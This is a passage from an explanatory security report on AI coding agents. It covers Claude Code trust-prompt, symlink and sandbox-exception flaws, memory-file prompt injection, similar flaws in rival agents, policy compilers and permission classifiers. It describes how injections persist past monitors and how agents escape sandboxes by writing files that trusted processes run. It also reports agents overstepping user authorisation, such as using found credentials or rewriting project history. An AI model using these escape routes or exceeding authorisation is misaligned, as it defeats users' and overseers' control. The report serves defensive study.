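The July flaw differs from the case Anthropic describes because the user had already said yes to a question. According to that question, Claude Code might run files with the user's permission, so the user could reasonably expect to be asked again before anything ran.

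Claude Code repeatedly relied on a project's contents before the user had agreed to trust the project. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how Claude Code read its permission mode from a project's settings before deciding whether to ask about trust, so a project could suppress the question. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.53, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33068*. GitLab also reports a case in which Claude Code started Yarn, a package installer, before the user had answered, and Yarn could run code from the project. A later flaw, listed by the security company Intruder, let a project pass for a folder the user already trusted, because Claude Code relied on a file in the project without validating it. Version 2.1.84 fixed that flaw.

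A repaired flaw can also return. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that a November 2025 update stopped one unsafe action at start-up, and that the firm Manifold Security found the same behaviour in a June 2026 release. Anthropic knew the rule against this behaviour by then, but any new feature that runs at start-up can break it again.

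### Paths checked before links were resolved

A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that points to a file or folder somewhere else. When a program opens the link, the operating system opens whatever it points to. Suppose a rule permits writing only in a workspace W. A program that checks the path p as written applies the rule

allow the write ⇔ p ∈ W,

but the data goes to resolve(p), the location at the end of the link. The check should therefore be

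allow the write ⇔ resolve(p) ∈ W.

Cowork resolves links before it checks paths, because a link in the folder the user shared could otherwise lead out of it. *CVE-2026-25724*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes this flaw in Claude Code, which could read a file through a link even if the user had forbidden access to the file. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.7. Even a correct check can fail if somebody changes the link after the check but before the write, so a program also has to make sure that it writes to the location it checked.

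GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) describes a flaw that let a sandboxed command and Claude Code's own process together write outside the workspace, though neither could do so alone. The command could create a link that pointed outside the workspace. Claude Code's own process, which runs outside the sandbox, then followed the link when it wrote files, without asking the user. GitLab rates the flaw critical, although exploiting it reliably required a prompt injection. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.64. A reviewer who tested each program separately would probably have missed it, because it arose when the trusted process treated a link made by an untrusted command as its own.

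### Processes that can grant exceptions

A process outside Claude Code's sandbox determines whether each shell command runs inside it. Anthropic warns that a persuasive injection or a tired user's approval can cause this process to run a command outside the sandbox.

The exception exists because some legitimate programs don't work inside the sandbox. When a command fails there, Claude may request to run it again outside. In manual mode the user decides, in auto mode a classifier decides, and in the mode that bypasses permission checks the command runs without approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user's rule that lets a command run without a prompt also approves running it outside the sandbox. The user may have written that rule expecting the sandbox to contain the command.

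Users can turn these retries off, but before version 2.1.285 a project's settings could override that choice, so the author of an untrusted project could influence whether the sandbox applied. Users can also list commands that always run outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns against listing a command that acts on files in the workspace, because Claude can write those files and so influence what runs with the user's full access.

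If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. This keeps the product working, but Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite default. Companies that rely on the sandbox should turn on the setting that makes Claude Code exit instead.

The first version of Cowork had no such exceptions. The whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no outside process had the authority to lift the limits. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't respond to the user. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts the files and network addresses that the agent's code can reach.

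### Local tool servers outside the boundary

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, which run on the user's computer, out of Cowork's virtual machine. They were harder to audit inside it and could break when it changed. Some also had to work with other programs on the computer, such as databases, which they couldn't do from inside the virtual machine.

A local server running outside the virtual machine has the same access as other software the user installs, so a tool call can have effects that the virtual machine would have blocked, which the user might not expect. The host can still check the call with argument rules like Progent's, but it can't control what the server does afterwards. Anthropic lets administrators decide which local servers to enable, if any. That is reasonable as long as they understand that each one lets the agent affect more things outside the virtual machine.

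Anthropic notes that Claude Code's hooks and the background monitors that come with plugins also run unconstrained on the user's computer. Developers can confine all of these with the program behind Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic has published it as open source, and it can enclose MCP servers and other processes.

### Memory that carries an injection into later sessions

A new session clears the agent's context, but the host may reload an injection from stored memory. Researchers at Cisco found that Claude Code copied the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, the instructions that shape how the model responds. The model treated these lines as the user's own guidance, although any program running with the user's rights could change the files. In Cisco's test, altered memory made Claude recommend storing a secret key in a project's source code.

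In version 2.1.50, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt, which reduced their authority over the model. It also told Cisco that it treats the machine's user, and any script running as that user, as fully trusted, and that users must vet the packages they install. This assumption is common for desktop software but weaker for an agent, which may suggest installing a package that the user then approves without knowing what it will change.

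In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested prompt injection through the memory files of Claude Code and Codex, with two models each. Outside content rarely got an agent to overwrite these files. But when the researchers planted instructions in the files directly, the instructions could affect both the current session and later ones. The researchers note that users can unknowingly plant such text, because people widely share and copy configuration files for agents.

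*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether injections carry over from one session to the next. In each of its 288 cases, the agent first encounters a malicious rule, and the researchers check whether the agent's memory has retained the rule. They then remove the original text and give the agent an ordinary task in a new session. In one example, an imported note wrongly names the attacker's company as the recipient of a reimbursement. When the user later asks for a routine expense summary, the agent includes that company in it.

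When an agent's memory had retained a rule from outside content, the agent followed it in 59.4% to 76.4% of cases, depending on the agent and model. In an average of 55.7% of cases, the agent followed the rule, completed the user's task and showed no sign of abnormal behaviour. A monitor that looked for failed tasks or erratic actions would therefore have missed most of the successful attacks.

These rates exclude injections that never reached memory. The first task also asked the agent to adopt a working convention, which probably made it more likely to store one. Wang and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with the finding by Gadgil and colleagues that outside content rarely changes memory files.

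Making memory read-only would keep out new injections, but it would also stop the agent from learning a user's preferences. A better repair is to record where each entry came from, so that a rule from an imported note can't be mistaken for the user's instruction. The monitor can then withdraw tools when the host loads an untrusted entry, as Dongol's proofs require.

### Reports from a sub-agent

A sub-agent may copy an injection from a web page into its report to the main agent. If the host trusts the report more than the page, the attacker's text gains authority. Anthropic describes this as an emerging risk and doesn't report an incident.

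The rule that FIDES applies to combined values would fix this by giving a report no more trust than the least trusted text it is based on. A host can safely place more trust in a report's form if it accepts only numbers or fixed choices, as in the design by Jacob and colleagues, but the values may still be false. In Claude Code, a sub-agent uses the same sandbox configuration as the main session, so giving it a risky page to read doesn't put tighter limits on its shell commands.

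### Similar flaws in other companies' products

Errors of this kind are common among coding agents:

- The security firm Wiz found that six coding assistants mishandled links, as Mascellino (2026), in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, reported in July; Amazon, Google and Cursor had fixed the flaw, Augment and Windsurf had not, and Anthropic disputed that it was a vulnerability.
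- Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, described seven ways past the limits of Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity, of which five now have fixes, while Google gave the two in Antigravity a lower priority because it considers them difficult to exploit.
- Manifold found eight flaws in seven coding agents that let a project's configuration run commands, and four had no fix when The Hacker News reported them on 2 September.
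- Four agents installed plugins without checking that they had received the reviewed version, according to Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*; by 21 September Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed this, Microsoft had not, and Google did not intend to because it is retiring the affected product.

Researchers were looking for these flaws, so the reports show how many products have them and not how often criminals exploit them.

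### Established tools and custom code

Anthropic concludes from its own products that developers should be wary of custom components. It relied on several established isolation tools, and none of them failed. These included the hypervisors that run Cowork's virtual machines, gVisor (which isolates containers) and seccomp (which restricts the requests a program can make to the Linux operating system). The failures were in the components Anthropic had built around these tools, such as the proxy that let Cowork's files out through a permitted domain.

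This is one company's account of three products over about two years, and Anthropic chose which incidents to include. It is good evidence that isolation tools with a long record can contain an agent in commercial use. It is much weaker evidence that custom components fail because they are custom, since the established and custom components did different jobs. A hypervisor has to keep code inside a virtual machine, whatever that code is for, while Anthropic's proxy had to allow only legitimate requests, and it applied the wrong rule. A well-tested proxy from another supplier would have let the same files out if Anthropic had given it the same list of domains.

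Established software can also be unsafe in a new role. Manifold traced its findings to Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. Git worked as designed, but the agents ran it in the background on folders that nobody had yet trusted, without overriding the project's configuration. The Hacker News notes that two established families of code editors, Visual Studio Code and JetBrains, once had the same kind of flaw in their trust prompts.

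Anthropic's experience therefore supports a narrower rule of using established tools for isolation and concentrating review on the code that decides what those tools allow. Its engineers worked this way before launching code execution in claude.ai, putting most of their review effort into the newer parts.

### What reviewers can check

The order of operations is the easiest thing to test. A reviewer can open an unfamiliar project and record every project file the agent's software acts on, every program it starts and every request it sends before the user answers the trust question. Any of these actions that the project could have influenced is a fault. Repeating the test for each release would catch a fix that has stopped working.

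Checking that mediation is complete takes longer, because the reviewer has to find every process that can change a file, start a program or open a connection, and then identify the rule that covers it. In Claude Code, these include file tools, hooks and local MCP servers as well as shell commands. Cohen and colleagues add services already running on the computer, such as container managers. An agent that can contact one may get it to do work that the sandbox forbids. They also warn against approving commands by name, because a command that normally only reads data may write files or start other programs when given certain arguments.

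The reviewer also needs to know who can write the files that trusted programs read. In nearly all the cases that Cohen and colleagues studied, the agent didn't have to break the sandbox. It only had to write something that a trusted program outside would later run, load or treat as safe. Let A be the set of files the agent can write, and T the set of files that programs outside the sandbox run or obey. Any file in

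A ∩ T

is a possible way out.

Claude Code's sandbox reduces this overlap by refusing writes to a list of files in the workspace, including its own settings, hooks, shell start-up files and the configuration of common code editors. Users can't exempt a file from the list without turning off file isolation altogether. But somebody has to extend the list whenever a trusted program starts to read a new file, and a coding agent mainly produces code that people intend to run. That code is always in the overlap if developers run it outside the sandbox, so builds and tests should run inside it until somebody has reviewed the changes.

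## Who sets the permissions, and can a user's approval be relied on?

A monitor can enforce the inbox agent's list of six allowed websites without error, but someone has to choose those sites. The user who asked for a summary of the morning's mail didn't mention websites, and no developer saw that request in advance.

The permissions an agent needs also change during a conversation. Christodorescu and colleagues extend their tracker comment example with a second request, to summarize the same issue. The host could clear the context and derive a new policy from the second request alone. That is safe, but the agent loses everything it had learned. If the host keeps the context, the policy has to change while untrusted text is present.

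Developers who do write rules often write ones that the agent's built-in controls can't enforce. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) looked for built-in Claude Code controls that could enforce the security rules in CLAUDE.md files, where developers write standing instructions in ordinary language. A classifier found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules, but human annotators upheld only about a third of such matches in a sample, so the real share is probably nearer 6%. The permission settings can't enforce a ban on committing secrets to a repository, for instance, because they don't inspect what files contain.

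### Administrators' rules and role limits

An administrator can set rules that apply to every task. In Progent, these handwritten rules sit in a layer above the ones that a model drafts for each task, and no lower layer can lift a ban in the handwritten layer. Shi and colleagues also allow several such layers in order of priority, so a company's rules can outrank a developer's. Lower layers cannot narrow a higher layer's permissions either, so an administrator who allows a tool without conditions cancels any limit that the task's own policy would have placed on it.

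Fixed rules have to cover everything an employee might do, so they tend to be broad. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes using them only as an upper limit. The agent would receive the permissions that its role allows and its current task needs, except for combinations that company policy prohibits. For example, policy could stop one task from both reading salaries and emailing outsiders, even if the role allows each separately. A classifier would judge what the task needs, but its mistakes couldn't give the agent permissions beyond the upper limit.

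Noyan hasn't yet tested whether this stops attacks. The work so far consists of 600 invented workplace requests, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needs. Revising the requests and the company policy together cut conflicts with the role ceilings from 46 to 3. Administrators may likewise find that limits that seemed sensible block ordinary work once they try them on specific tasks.

### Compiling a written policy

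Many organisations already have written rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns such rules into checks on tool calls.

1. A program splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules. It must choose each rule's condition from a fixed list that a person has prepared. The compiler repeats this step five times.
3. Ordinary code compares each candidate with the definitions of the agent's tools, repairs or rejects faulty ones, and keeps the rules that most of the five runs produced.
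4. While the agent works, ordinary code checks each call against the rules. It takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent's claim that the user approved a transfer has no effect.

The third step is necessary because the rules a language model writes often can't work. Given a shop's instruction to authenticate customers first, the model wrote a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had been authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. The checks found structural faults in 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks on a separate batch of candidates, 8 of the airline's 14 final rules and 3 of the shop's 5 could not function.

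A rule can also run without error but misstate the policy. A telecom company's policy told staff to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiler turned this into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by applying the rules to recordings of an unrestricted agent. In sessions where the agent had completed its task, the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests.

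They tested the compiled rules on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer service agents with its own written policies. The share of state-changing calls that broke the policy, measured against a separate set of handwritten rules, fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The airline agent made a third as many changes as before but completed more tasks, because the benchmark counts a forbidden change as a failure. Its chance of completing a task in three trials in a row rose from 23.0% to 37.0%. The shop agent's task completion did not change significantly.

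AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four settings. The agent used the open model Gemma 4 26B.

| Setting | Attack success, no rules | Attack success, compiled rules | Tasks completed without attack, no rules | Tasks completed without attack, compiled rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
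| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

How much legitimate work the compiled rules block depends on whether users name the things they want the agent to act on. The rules mostly prevent the agent from writing to a person, channel or address that the user didn't mention. In the Slack tasks, the agent is supposed to find many of these by reading, so the rules block most of the legitimate work. The researchers knew the benchmark's attacks when they wrote the policies, and they adjusted the banking policy after seeing how it affected ordinary tasks, so the figures may somewhat overstate how well the policies work.

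### Deriving permissions from the task

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack already publish, so nobody has to write a policy. The agent first submits a plan of its tool calls. Ordinary code then works out the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan and asks the user to approve any that the agent doesn't yet have.

Finding the smallest set takes some calculation, because several scopes can allow the same operation. In Google Calendar this is true of 24 of 37 operations. Let xᵥ be 1 if the system requests scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and let cost(v) be the number of operations that v allows. MiniScope minimises

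Σᵥ cost(v) · xᵥ

subject to the condition that, for every planned call e,

Σ xᵥ ≥ 1, summed over the scopes v that allow e.

An exact solver handles this quickly, and MiniScope adds only 1 to 6% to the agent's running time.

The user's choices resemble those on a phone: allow once, allow for this session, always allow, or don't allow. The system keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and refuses any call outside the approved scopes. Temporary permissions expire when the session ends.

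Zhu and colleagues also asked language models to choose the scopes. The leading commercial models of 2025 found the smallest set in 70 to 83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20 to 34%. MiniScope scores 100% because its own solver defines the right answer, but the comparison still shows that models often choose broader scopes than a plan needs.

MiniScope's solver finds the minimum permissions for the agent's plan, but that plan may not match what the user asked for. In one example, a user asks for a reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope correctly calculates that this needs full access to Gmail, so the attack is stopped only if the user refuses that access. MiniScope also does not prevent attacks that stay within an approved scope, such as sending a permitted message to the wrong person.

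In Zhu and colleagues' simulation of three months of Gmail requests, the system asked for confirmation on 18 to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. When a language model simulated the user, asking about each operation separately required about four times as many confirmations as the system did. The study did not measure how well people would answer these confirmation requests.

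### Letting a model draft the policy

In Progent, a language model drafts the permission rules from the user's request, so nobody has to write a policy or publish scopes. The rules can be much stricter than limits based on a role, but they can only be as specific as the request.

Yu and colleagues reran Progent on AgentDojo's bank tasks, with Gemma 4 as both the agent and the policy writer. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. Of the 16 attacks that succeeded, 12 were on two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the other four were on refunds. The user didn't give the recipient's account in any of these tasks, so the model couldn't restrict payments to that account.

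The compiled bank rules stopped all of these attacks because they allow payments only to accounts the user has named or paid before. The rules also refused a legitimate payment for one of the bills because the payee was new. Because the administrator's general rule doesn't depend on how the user phrases a request, it is safer here but can't adapt to unusual requests.

### Do people read what they approve?

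MiniScope depends on users to make good permission decisions, and so does Progent when it asks a person to approve expanded permissions. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

Most commands a coding agent runs are harmless, so even careful users would approve most of them. An experiment in the same article is better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

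The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also ran the study to support a product that replaces these prompts. Even so, the decline over a session fits what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, and low stakes alone wouldn't explain it.

Users also approve actions in advance. In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without further approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which amounts to allowing almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

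Users might read permission prompts more carefully if there were fewer of them. In Anthropic's internal use, Claude Code's sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%, because commands inside it no longer need individual approval. The content of a prompt also matters. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably reflect taste rather than safety concerns, but they show that people do stop and read when they have an opinion about the answer.

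### A classifier in place of the user

Claude Code's auto mode, now the default on most plans, uses a language-model classifier to decide approvals. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read-only tools and edits to files within the project proceed without review. So do commands covered by the user's own rules, unless those rules are broad enough to allow arbitrary code. The classifier reviews everything else.

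The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. An injection in a web page therefore can't reach it directly, and the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. But the classifier may be unable to determine where a value came from. If the agent wants to cancel a job whose number the user never gave, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the number or invented it.

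The review has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flagged.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data out missed, from 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

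An agent is overeager when it tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, such as by using a credential it happened to find. With only 52 cases, the classifier's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

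Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the testers' experiment, many more than the testers refused. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so having them check its approvals would have added very little. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for important infrastructure, and says the classifier is not a substitute for that review.

Independent results are less favourable. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the checkers in three products on actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Claude Code's checker missed 67% of them, Codex's 92% and Qwen Code's 80%. Adding an explicit statement of what the user had authorised reduced the miss rates to 8% for Claude Code, 20 to 26% for Codex and 20% for Qwen Code, and the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. The samples were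 small, with between 24 and 84 unauthorised actions per product.

Using a stronger model from the same company didn't reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code. It reduced them for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model declined to judge any of the actions sent to the second stage, and Claude Code blocks actions that get no verdict. The checkers' main problem seems to have been the lack of a clear policy, which a better model can't supply if the user never stated one.

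### Progent's four approval settings

Shi and colleagues tested four ways of handling changes to a Progent policy on AgentDojo.

| Setting | What happens to the policy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | The first policy stays in force for the whole task | 2.5% |
| Deny | Progent applies narrowings and refuses expansions | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Approve | Progent applies narrowings and expansions | 1.0% |
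| Human review | A person checks the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Only 6% of updates were expansions that needed approval, so a reviewer would be interrupted rarely, and only for a real increase in the agent's power. The settings that update the policy do better than the fixed one mainly because updates that narrow it remove permissions the task no longer needs. Refusing every expansion is slightly safer than approving them all, but it prevents the agent from finishing tasks such as the emailed to-do list.

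The 0% result depends on an unusually good reviewer. Shi and colleagues assume the reviewer has strong security awareness, corrects the first policy before the agent starts, never allows payments to arbitrary recipients, and rejects any policy expansion that adds a malicious address. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones while working on something else, and most approved it.

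Even an attentive user may fail to recognise a malicious address. Someone who asked the agent to pay a bill, for example, may not know the supplier's account number. The 0% result shows that Progent's rules can express the right limits and that a well-informed person can recognise them. A real user's result would probably fall between 0% and the 1.0% for automatic approval, at least on these attacks.

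### A fixed boundary or a flexible one

Anthropic argues that administrators should set an absolute, always-on boundary where approving an exception takes expertise the typical user lacks. It applied this to Cowork, whose users are mostly office workers who can't be expected to judge a shell command. Claude Code originally relied on approvals because its users are developers, who can read such commands. The experiment with professional testers weakens that distinction, because the ability to understand a command doesn't help users who approve it without reading it.

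The argument for flexible permissions is that a boundary set in advance will often be wrong. The compiled rules for Slack stopped every attack but left the agent able to complete only one task in seven. People who can't get their work done may turn the protection off, leaving them with neither a boundary nor a review. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode partly because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass permission checks.

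The evidence favours a fixed boundary for actions that are hard to undo or that users can't assess, such as sending files to an unfamiliar address. Approval is more useful for questions users can answer from their own knowledge, such as whether they meant to pay a particular person. Showing users the exact action also helps, since approving a whole tool leaves room for an injected call, as Dongol's proofs show. Auto mode already works partly this way, with a classifier designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

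### What an over-broad policy costs

Even perfect enforcement doesn't protect against a permission that should not have been granted. Zhu and colleagues compared the access that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested in 2025 with the access their tools needed, and found that six connectors requested too much. ChatGPT's Gmail connector had only tools for reading, which needed a scope allowing 32 operations, but it requested access to 50, including changing and deleting messages. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the connector or stole a token could have used all 50.

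Narrower policies can leave costly gaps too. The compiled bank rules treat any payment to a previous payee as requested by the user. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, injections caused such payments in 11 of 140 test cases, for a simulated total of $41,250. The agent sent $40,000 of that in a task where the user had only asked a question. AgentDojo recorded no successful attacks, because none of the money reached the attacker's account. Yu and colleagues suggest requiring each payment to match a request for that particular payment, but they haven't tested such a rule.
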